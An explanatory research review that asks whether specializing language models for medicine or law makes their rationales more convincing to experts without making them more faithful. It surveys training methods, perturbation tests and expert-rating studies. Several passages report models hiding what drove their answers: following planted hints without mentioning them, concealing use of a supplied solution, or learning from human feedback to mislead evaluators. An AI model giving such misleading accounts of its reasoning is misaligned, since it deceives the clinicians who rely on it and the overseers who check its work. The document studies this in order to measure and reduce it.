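# Does domain specialization make AI explanations more persuasive to experts without making them more faithful?

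## Convincing explanations, faithful explanations and specialized models

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which also enables it to answer questions in prose. A model asked to diagnose a patient will usually give reasons as well, and the text of those reasons is called the rationale. It may come before or after the answer, and a rationale that works step by step towards a final answer is called a chain of thought. Companies and universities train general models further for medicine, law or another profession, which is called domain specialization. Specialized models tend to write in the profession's own terms, and a doctor may well find their explanations more convincing. But even a close reading can't establish whether those explanations also describe more accurately what produced the answer.

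### Plausible, faithful, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg took these terms from earlier writers and insisted that anyone evaluating an explanation say which quality they are testing. They thought conflating the two was dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the model's real reasons.

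Correctness is a third property, meaning whether the diagnosis is right or whether a statement in the rationale is true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

A decision driver is a feature of the input or prompt that, if changed, would change the model's answer. A rationale is faithful if it presents the decision drivers, and nothing else, as its reasons. A clinical case can show convincingness and faithfulness separately.

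In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a model trained on old medical records to predict the risk of epilepsy. Its rationale cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which reassures the physician, but the prediction is really based on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment. If the patient turns out not to have epilepsy, the rationale will have given the physician confidence in a wrong prediction. A neurologist might ask for better markers, but the example still shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

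If the same model wrote that the risk is high because the appointment falls on a Tuesday, that rationale would be faithful, but no doctor would accept it. The prediction would still be wrong, but this rationale would be the more useful of the two because the doctor would reject the prediction.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates correctness alone with a medical student who memorizes that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium, and who may do well in multiple-choice exams as a result. Suppose a model uses the same rule and correctly answers "delirium" for a confused 82-year-old. Its rationale attributes the answer to a normal potassium result, which had no influence on the answer and which a physician would find a strange reason to give.

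Real cases usually mix these properties. A rationale is especially difficult for an expert when it is convincing and reaches the right answer but misstates what led the model there, because nothing about the current patient will reveal the mistake. It becomes a problem when the next confused 82-year-old has had a stroke.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking experts to rate faithfulness directly, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Doctors' ratings measure plausibility, plus whatever the doctors can check against their medical knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating improvements in people's performance as evidence that explanations are faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better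 at their task without learning anything about how the model decides. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read must leave something out.

### What each kind of training rewards

Developers of medical models usually start from a general one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), sorts the training methods into continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and divides the last by whether the signal comes from explicit rewards or from comparisons between responses. Every method trains the model to raise or lower some number, and the question is whether that number depends at all on how well the model's rationale matches what drove its decision.

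Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-word prediction, using the profession's texts, such as journal articles or clinical notes. The training signal is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. One model in the survey, EHR-R1, was trained on 3.5 million patient records. This training supplies the profession's vocabulary and can also change the factors that drive the model's answers, because a model trained on cardiology texts may respond to different features of a case. But the model isn't answering questions at this stage, so there is no decision to check an explanation against.

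Fine-tuning on rationales gives the model worked examples to imitate. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model from Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, shows where such examples come from. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o attempts an exam question, and a second call to GPT-4o compares the result with the answer key. After a failure the first model tries again by one of four moves, which the procedure picks at random: explore a new path, backtrack, verify or correct. When a search succeeds, GPT-4o rewrites the whole thing as one flowing monologue, complete with "hmm" and "wait". Chen and colleagues then trained smaller models on 20,000 of these monologues. The quantity that training reduces is

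$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{rationale}, \text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

which is small when the student model (with parameters $\theta$) gives high probability to the exact text in the example. The student's own drivers appear nowhere in it. What the student copies is a tidied record of another model's search. Jacovi and Goldberg had made the same point about an older design, in which a separate component learned to write explanations from human examples: plausibility dominates, and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

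Careful data selection does not change this. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report on a current medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes using a language model to score each training example for medical accuracy, relevance, completeness, logical consistency and evidential support. Explicit reasoning must also be consistent and support its intermediate claims. These criteria all concern the text and the case. Selecting for them should make rationales more correct and probably more persuasive. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue systems, describes supervised fine-tuning in that setting as mainly teaching the domain's style, common patterns of clinical reasoning and a suitable tone.

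Imitation could still help indirectly. When a model writes its chain of thought first, that chain is part of its input when it produces the answer. Training on examples where the answer follows from the chain might therefore make the answer depend more on the chain. The formula above neither requires nor rules out this effect, so only testing the trained model can show whether it occurs.

The third method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lets the model write its own rationale and then scores the result. In the second stage of HuatuoGPT-o1's training, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response without prior reasoning 0, and a further term discouraged drift from the starting model. The smaller version's average over seven medical and biological benchmarks rose from 59.8% to 63.9%. The content of the rationale is not directly rewarded, so a quite different rationale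 that ended in the same answer would get the same score. Training does indirectly discourage reliance on irrelevant features, since a model that relies on the weekday of the appointment will get more questions wrong, but it does not penalize a rationale for misdescribing the features that drove the answer.

Some "accuracy" rewards are less pure than they sound. *CURE-Med* (2026), on medical reasoning in many languages, combines three scores:

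$$R = 0.65\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{language}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first score comes from another language model, which is instructed to give full marks when the reasoning is clinically sound and matches the reference in meaning. A persuasive but unfaithful rationale also reads as sound, so it could score well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, makes approval the explicit target. As *PrivMedChat* sets out the steps, developers first fine-tune the model on reference responses. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. Finally they train the first model to maximize

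$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and the second term a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned starting point. A related method skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly; Ren and colleagues report its use to align one medical model, MedFound, with experts' preferences.

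The score $r_\phi$ depends only on the prompt and the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows why this matters, using a prompt that contains a mathematics problem, its solution, and an instruction not to use the solution. A response scores well if it reaches the right answer without mentioning the solution, but loses points if it states that the model used it. Neither the reward model nor a human judge can tell whether the model worked out the answer or copied it. The paper proposes running the prompt again without the solution, checking whether the answer changes, and adding that finding to the reward model's input. This made misleading explanations less common in the paper's controlled settings. The added finding makes the training signal depend on a decision driver, which none of the medical rewards described above do.

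In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) trained a small general model on 2,000 medical prompts. They rewarded length (up to 50 words), varied vocabulary and sentence-ending punctuation, and penalized answers under five words. The resulting explanations were longer and had more sentences. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not encode medical correctness. This is an extreme example of specialization, but it shows that training can target only the look of an explanation.

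### The argument that training favours plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues generalized from such observations, arguing that models' explanations sound plausible by default because learning from trillions of words of human writing pushes models towards human-like answers. RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to a human evaluator, which is much the same as rewarding plausibility. They "posit" that the aims of RLHF could conflict with faithful explanation, but report no experiment that measures such a conflict.

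Two steps in the argument are questionable. First, human raters reward more than coherence, and a clinician who knows the right drug will mark down the wrong one. Second, a signal that doesn't depend on faithfulness gives no reason to expect faithfulness to fall. If the easiest way to write a convincing rationale were to reason in the way it describes, both qualities would rise together. The argument works better as a reason not to *expect* faithfulness to improve, which is enough for the claim about specialized models. Stronger evidence points in the same direction, including an experiment in which models learned from human feedback to mislead their evaluators, though an attempt to replicate it failed.

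But Agarwal and colleagues also list fine-tuning on domain data as a promising route to *more* faithful explanations, provided the data pair explanations with correct reasoning patterns. This condition addresses correctness, but they don't explain why a model that imitates correct reasoning would therefore report its own reasoning.

### Four kinds of perturbation test

A rationale's text doesn't reveal what drove the model's answer, so researchers use perturbation tests, in which they change the input or the rationale and observe whether the answer and the rationale respond accordingly. The four main kinds of test rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

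One kind of test edits the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with rows of dots, then had the model answer. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. That answer plainly depended on the chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions. If the answer stays the same after the chain is damaged, the model did not need the chain. Lanham and colleagues do not equate this with unfaithfulness, since a rationale written after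 the conclusion was settled may still describe the grounds accurately. A chain that the model does use may also leave something out.

Another kind of test edits the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. It chose acetazolamide and explained why. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its new rationale still discussed *acute* mountain sickness. The unchanged answer proves little here, because the original answer often remains defensible after a clinical edit. Xu and colleagues therefore record both whether the answer changes and whether the rationale reflects the new word.

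Experimenters who plant a hint in a prompt know in advance of one possible influence on the model's answer, so they can check whether its explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose models from 2025 100 medical licensing questions, with an added line that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When a model switches to the hinted option but gives only clinical reasons, its explanation has left out something that influenced the answer. The test's weakness is that an explicit hint is cruder than most of what influences a model in a clinic.

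The last kind compares a whole set of influences with a whole set of stated reasons. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, divide a question into concepts, such as the patient's age or vital signs. For each concept $C$ in question $x$ they have a second language model rewrite the question with that concept changed or removed, and they measure how far the distribution of answers moves:

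$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of answers agree and grows as they diverge. The formula gives the concept's causal effect. They also estimate how often the model's rationales, for the original and the altered questions, cite the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the causal effects and these rates across concepts. It is high when the rationales cite the concepts that affect the answer and leave out those that don't.

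In this invented example of the arithmetic, age, fever and sex shift a model's answer by the amounts below, and the rationale cites age and fever but not sex.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Cited in the rationale | Effect minus its mean (0.25) | Citation minus its mean (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.40 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Fever | 0.05 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| Sex | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.67 |

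Multiply the last two columns row by row and add: the total is −0.05. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 0.065 and 0.667, gives

$$r = \frac{-0.05}{\sqrt{0.065 \times 0.667}} \approx -0.24.$$

The rationale includes a reason that had little effect and omits one that had a considerable effect. If it had cited age and sex and left out fever, the correlation would have been about 0.96.

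Suppose a skilled clinician rewrites the original rationale, changing "has a fever" to "febrile on presentation", adding a remark about prevalence to the mention of age, and including a tidy differential diagnosis. An expert would very likely rate the new version higher. But it still cites age and fever and omits sex, so the citations remain 1, 1, 0 and the correlation remains −0.24. The correlation could change only if the rewrite changed which concepts the rationale presents as reasons.

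The correlation is undefined when a rationale cites all three concepts, because its citations then don't vary. With so few concepts, a single value can also change the result substantially, which is why Matton and colleagues pool information across questions. One of their real cases resembles the invented one. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, and the question is about her long-term treatment. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest influence on the answer was her mental status on arrival (0.32), which the explanations never mentioned. They always mentioned her vital signs, whose effect was 0.07. This mismatch is clearer than the score itself, which was −0.27 with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

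### The claim in three parts

The claim that specialization makes explanations more persuasive to experts without making them more faithful can now come apart into statements that evidence can support or refute one at a time:

1. Specialization raises experts' ratings of a model's rationales.
2. Specialization does not raise the faithfulness of those rationales.
3. Experts act on the more convincing rationale.

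The clearest evidence for the first two comes from comparing a specialized model with the general model it was built from. Google's medical model MedGemma is a convenient example. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the text-only version with 27 billion parameters had no continued pretraining on medical text. Its developers followed the recipe of the general model Gemma 3 and added medical questions to the final stages of training, with many responses from a larger teacher model for it to imitate. Comparing it with Gemma 3 of the same size therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the medical training. Comparing models from different families would mix that effect with those of size, age and general ability.

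To test the first statement, experts would rate rationales from both models without knowing which model wrote which. Specialization may also improve the answers, and doctors will prefer a rationale that ends in the right diagnosis, so the fair comparison is between rationales for the same answer. The second statement calls for perturbation tests on the same pair of models. Finding no visible difference on thirty questions would be very weak evidence that specialization doesn't improve faithfulness, but a clear rise in faithfulness would refute the statement for the model tested. The kind of training may matter too. Unlike RLHF, training that rewards correct answers does not directly reward persuasion. General chat models have usually been through RLHF before they are specialized, so some of the gain in persuasiveness may already be present in both models.

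The third statement is about behaviour, so ratings cannot establish it. Testing it requires experts to make a decision, see the model's answer with a more or less convincing rationale, and then keep or change their decision. The test has to include cases where the model is wrong as well as cases where it is right. If doctors admired a rationale but still checked the chart, the first two statements would still be true but much less dangerous.

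## Whether specialization raises experts' ratings

An early test of the first statement, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), compared two Google models. Flan-PaLM was a general model trained to follow instructions. Med-PaLM was Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine by instruction prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters on a few example answers. Both models and a panel of clinicians answered 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India then rated the answers without knowing their source.

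| Raters' judgement of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM nearly matched the clinicians in most rows, but not in the last, which covers incorrect content. Its rate of incorrect content was 2.6 points higher than Flan-PaLM's, a difference of about four answers, which is too few to show a real decline. Still, raters found such content in Med-PaLM's answers about 13 times as often as in the clinicians', even though they judged both sets of answers equally in line with consensus. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write more detailed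 answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes.

These ratings are only indirect evidence about explanations, because the raters judged answers to patients' questions, not reasons for a diagnosis. Only one clinician rated each answer. Flan-PaLM is also a weak baseline by current standards, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much specialization would add to a newer model.

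### A newer pair with and without documents

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared MedGemma with the general Gemma model of the same size. Each model wrote conclusions for published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It worked from the abstracts of all the pooled studies in one condition and from only the meta-analysis's title in the other, breaking the title into smaller questions and answering them from memory. Three language models scored the conclusions for 81 meta-analyses from 0 to 5, based on how closely their meaning matched the published conclusions. Human annotators scored a sample of 20 on the same scale.

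| Condition | Judges | MedGemma's lead over Gemma | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With abstracts | Models | 0.140 | 0.054 |
| With abstracts | People | 0.150 | 0.292 |
| Title only | Models | 0.403 | 0.004 |
| Title only | People | 0.433 | 0.203 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. With abstracts, neither human nor model judges found a significant difference. With only the title, the model judges clearly preferred MedGemma. Human judges gave it a slightly larger lead in that condition than the model judges did, but 20 meta-analyses are too few to establish it. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 1.12 points, which includes both no advantage and a very large one. Reliably detecting an effect of the observed size would take roughly 90 meta-analyses, more than the benchmark contains.

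The nine annotators whom Ha and colleagues call medical experts were three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth, each with around two years' experience. None was a physician. They scored conclusions against a reference text and did not rate rationales, so a persuasive conclusion that contradicted the published one should have scored badly.

MedGemma's advantage shrank when the abstracts supplied the facts, which hints that its medical training mainly added knowledge. A more professional style should have impressed the judges in both conditions. This evidence is weak, though, because the scoring rules required judges to compare meaning, so style could have little effect on the scores.

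### Clinicians' ratings before and after fine-tuning

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on about 17,000 hospital notes, using explanations based on official diagnostic criteria. Clinicians rated the correctness of explanations from two of the models on a five-point scale. Most scores were 2 or 3 before fine-tuning and 3 or 4 afterwards. One of the two, Med42, was already a medical model, so its improvement reflects further specialization. Clinicians also rated its explanations somewhat more complete after fine-tuning, giving them 26 top marks for completeness, up from 18.

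A smaller comparison gave less consistent results. *TC3-VLM* describes a model for battlefield casualty care that reads both images and text. Two clinicians compared its answers with those of its base model on 40 questions, in random order and with the option of a tie. One preferred the fine-tuned model on 52% of questions and the other on 78%. The developers left out a newer pair of models because the base model was so wordy that the clinicians might have recognized it. This precaution was sensible, but it also shows a limit of blinding, since hiding a model's name does not hide its style.

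Both studies favour the first statement, at least for answers as a whole. Whether they show that specialization makes rationales more *convincing* depends on what the raters judged.

### What a rating can reveal

*Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, to predict whether 390 patients would reach remission within 12 weeks on a single antidepressant. A psychiatrist and two psychiatry residents read the model's rationales for the 256 patients whose outcome it had predicted correctly. On average, they rated the rationales 4.3 out of 5 for medical correctness and 4.2 for helpfulness. The researchers added a summary of published research to the prompt but did not train the model further, so these ratings cannot show an effect of specialization.

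Nobody rated the other 134 rationales, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the scores. A convincing rationale would do the most harm in these unrated cases. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) call this risk an "evaluation illusion", meaning that a fluent explanation can look clinically convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong. Some of the 256 correct predictions must also have been lucky, since guessing gets a yes-or-no question right fairly often. The raters also disagreed about how well the rationales fitted the predictions. The psychiatrist's average score for this was 3.4, and one resident's was 4.9.

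The anesthesiology study did involve a specialized model. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3, a small general model, to grade patients before surgery, from I for a healthy patient to V for one close to death. Two anesthesiologists read 40 patients' records and the model's rationales, without seeing the predicted grade or the model's name. In 86% of their ratings, they reported no invented facts in the rationale, and they judged 91% of the rationales consistent with the principles of the grading system.

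Hiding the predicted grade kept its accuracy from influencing how raters judged the text, but it also kept them from noticing when the text accompanied a wrong grade. The sample covered grades I to IV, and in the main accuracy test the model misgraded every grade I patient and put most grade IV patients in grade III. Raters could therefore judge a rationale coherent even when the model had made a serious mistake about the patient.

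These rationales were only weakly linked to the model's grading. The researchers fine-tuned the model with only the grades as targets, and they generated the rationales with a separate prompt that they did not use when measuring accuracy. They concede that such rationales can be plausible without being faithful. The comparison with the original Llama-3 is also flawed, because in 10 of the 40 cases that model produced template-like text instead of an explanation. Raters could easily have told the two models apart, and a preference for the tuned model would partly reflect its ability to follow the instruction.

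In Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues' *PROSLEX* (2026), four general-purpose models read the facts of Indian criminal cases, predicted which statutes applied and explained why. Legal experts then scored from 0 to 4 how well each explanation supported the predicted statute, so a coherent argument for the wrong statute should also get a 4. GPT-4 averaged 3.91, with full marks for 47 of 49 explanations.

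A model can also predict the right statute but justify it badly. In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted a charge of rioting but cited a passage about a scuffle, which does not establish the legal elements of the offence. The experts had marked a different passage, in which a doctor alleged that the accused led a gang into a hospital and assaulted him. Some scores are hard to understand. One explanation for a charge of destroying evidence cited a claim for 12% additional compensation and still received a 4, which looks like an error by the rater or in the published table.

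Adhikary and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller legal models, which predicted statutes but wrote no explanations for the experts to rate. In another study, lawyers rated a specialized model's explanations at three stages of its training.

All these raters read a fixed text and ran no perturbation test, so their scores do not measure faithfulness. The same is true of the five physicians who gave general chatbots blinded ratings in Afolabi and colleagues' study.

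Experts asked to score faithfulness are still judging plausibility, so even full agreement among them would not show that an explanation is faithful. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations on three qualities, including faithfulness. Their agreement on faithfulness was −0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure somewhat overstates their disagreement, because the measure drops when one verdict dominates, and the majority verdict fell into the same category in 42 of 50 cases.

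### Better answers or better style

A specialized model may earn its higher ratings. Suppose experts give rationales an average score of $r_1$ when the answer is right and $r_0$ when it is wrong, and that the model is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its average rating is then

$$\bar r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

If $r_1 = 4$ and $r_0 = 2$, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% lifts the average from 3.0 to 3.4. Experts would then rate the specialized model higher without finding its rationale for any given answer more convincing.

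Something like this probably happened in Zhou and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning raised their models' diagnostic accuracy by more than two-thirds, from a baseline of around 20%. On diseases absent from the training data, the relative gain was 28% to 42%. The explanations also matched the evidence annotated in the notes more often. The clinicians had good reason to rate correctness higher, so their ratings are weak evidence that style misled anyone.

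Other results are harder to attribute to better accuracy. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on the same medical data. Three language models then judged each specialized version against its original on difficult cases written by clinicians, and their majority vote favoured five of the six specialized versions. For the largest model, Apertus-70B, the judges preferred the specialized version 90% of the time, and its average score on medical exam questions also rose by about five points. For Gemma-3-27B, the exam score changed by only 0.58 points, which is within the margin of error, yet all three judges still preferred the specialized version.

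Length could explain the judges' preference, since every specialized version wrote longer answers, but for Gemma the preference had almost no correlation with the difference in length. Adjusting for length had a much larger effect on HealthBench, a separate test for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The adjustment roughly halved the gain for four of the models and turned it into a loss for Gemma and one other.

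Specialization may therefore have made Gemma's answers more appealing without making them more accurate. This conclusion is uncertain, because multiple-choice exams can miss improvements in how a model handles an open-ended case, and no clinician rated these models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had checked their judges against clinicians' earlier choices and found moderate agreement, but only on pairs where the clinicians had been unanimous.

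In most of the MeditronFO pairs, the largest HealthBench gains were in completeness, while communication quality fell in four pairs. In the *TC3-VLM* study, fine-tuning raised a model judge's scores more for completeness (0.76 points out of 5) than for medical accuracy (0.48). In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 50 pairs of predictions and their reasoning from a model before and after training. It preferred the trained version's medical knowledge in 92% of pairs and its clinical reasoning in 78%.

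Completeness can make an answer better. Some of the largest gains in MeditronFO concerned emergency referrals, and an answer that omits a needed referral is worse. But a rationale can also become more complete by listing findings that had no influence on the decision, which makes it less faithful. Experts would probably reward both kinds of addition.

A specialized model's advantage may sometimes come largely from matching what the reader expects. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians rated hospital discharge summaries on a scale from 9 to 45. The general model Mixtral 8×7B had a median of 28, which fine-tuning raised to 33. Putting four examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised it to 32. Four examples can't give a model much medical knowledge, but they can indicate what a good summary contains. The same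 may not hold for explanations, since the physicians were rating summaries.

There is also evidence that style alone does not explain experts' ratings. *MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of leading models. The models' ranking stayed stable after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, so clinicians were evidently responding to more than those two features. However, this adjustment would not remove the effect of professional vocabulary or a confident tone.

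In a blinded comparison reported in *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared rationales from a specialized model with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. However, the researchers had selected cases in which the specialized model's rationale already looked better on the qualities the physicians would judge, and had required that rationale to be at least 500 characters long. The specialized model was also not a version of GPT-5.

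## The same model before and after further training

Like ratings, faithfulness scores are easiest to interpret when they come from one model before and after further training, since its size and original pretraining stay the same. If $F$ is the score, the difference

$$\Delta = F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}$$

is the effect of that training run, plus noise.

Training a model on medicine can also teach it a new answer format or weaken older skills. To isolate the effect of the medical content, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model in the same way on non-medical questions and compare how the two copies changed.

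### Fine-tuning on answers

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) came close to this design in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of three question sets: MedQA, from US medical licensing exams; CosmosQA, which tests common sense about short passages; and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Only GSM8K included worked solutions, so fine-tuning on the other two sets trained the models to give answers without reasons. They then tested every version on all three sets and on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams.

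To measure faithfulness, they adapted three of Lanham and colleagues' tests: cutting the chain short, replacing steps with dots, and rewording. They made each change after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and counted how often the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer after cuts or dots suggests that the chain is unfaithful. Rewording leaves the argument intact, so in that test a changed answer suggests unfaithfulness.

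In one of their examples, a 16-year-old fell on her hand while playing basketball. Her X-ray was normal, but the hollow at the base of her thumb was tender. After training on MedQA, GPT-3.5 restated these findings, said she might have fractured a small wrist bone, noted that an early X-ray can miss such a fracture, and recommended a cast. When the researchers cut everything from the explanation except the opening restatement, the model still recommended the cast.

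Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but it did change them for Llama. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama's answers generally stayed the same more often when its reasoning was cut short or replaced with dots, and on average they changed more often when the reasoning was reworded. All three tests therefore pointed to less faithful reasoning. The versions trained on GSM8K did better. Lobo and colleagues report an average fall in faithfulness across the four test sets, but the average doesn't show how much of the fall came from Llama. They show the changes only as curves on charts, so the direction is clearer than the size.

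Their accuracy figures are more precise. These are the results on MedQA before and after training on MedQA:

| Model | Direct answer | Answer after a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7% → 75.2% | 85.8% → 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% → 57.4% | 75.2% → 70.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0% → 58.4% | 64.2% → 57.4% |

Before the medical training, writing a chain of thought first raised Llama's accuracy by 11 points. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by one point. The training had rewarded answers given without a chain, and the model got better at those while its chains became less useful. When the researchers made the trainable part of the model smaller or larger, training still raised direct accuracy by five or six points and lowered accuracy with a chain by 7 to 18 points. If a chain no longer improves the answer, it isn't surprising that the answer often stays the same without it.

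Medical content was probably not the cause, since training on common-sense questions had much the same effect. The contrast with mathematics is also hard to interpret, because the medical version of Llama may have changed more than the mathematical one. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, was 20 times as high for MedQA as for GSM8K.

This kind of training doesn't seem to make rationales more persuasive either. Given a case of a man with a painful eye and blurred vision, the original Llama wrote six steps in favour of herpes simplex, then chose herpes zoster. After training on CosmosQA it also chose herpes zoster, but its rationale was ten near-identical statements that the man's symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention, which would not convince an ophthalmologist. Developers who fine-tune on written rationales should be able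 to avoid this repetition, so the result may not carry over to their models.

The content of the training examples seems to matter. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares training on correct labels with training on explanations constructed to fit the model's own predictions. On a task of classifying the sentiment of short texts, training on the constructed explanations raised the scores of 13-billion-parameter models on three faithfulness tests by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292. Training on correct labels often raised scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from medical rationales that recorded another model's search, so they were not constructed to fit its own predictions.

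Other training methods have also weakened the connection between chain and answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that the chain had less effect on the answers of Mistral-7B, a small general model, both after supervised fine-tuning and after training on people's preferences. Preference training did reduce the influence of irrelevant changes to the instructions, though. In models that read images as well as text, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the share of responses with both a correct answer and a consistent chain generally fell relative to accuracy during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This measure checks only whether the chain supports the answer, so it can't show whether the chain produced the answer.

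### Using a chain and describing a decision

Lanham and colleagues' warning that an unused chain of reasoning may still be accurate also applies to these results. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model decided). In the wrist case, the later steps had no visible effect on the answer, but the tenderness near the thumb may well have led the model to recommend a cast. If so, the rationale gave the right reason. To find out, someone would have to remove the tenderness from the question and see whether the recommendation changed.

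Siegel and colleagues tested the faithfulness of explanations by inserting a word into a question and checking whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. In one example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to decide whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, initially gave 99.8% probability to the option that the text doesn't settle the question. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave 93.8% to the option that he is outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

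This distinction may explain why researchers disagree about large models. Lobo and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers depended less on its reasoning chains than the smaller models' answers did. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that, by their measures, larger ones were consistently more faithful. A more capable model may need a written chain less and still describe its reasons better.

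### Higher scores after instruction tuning

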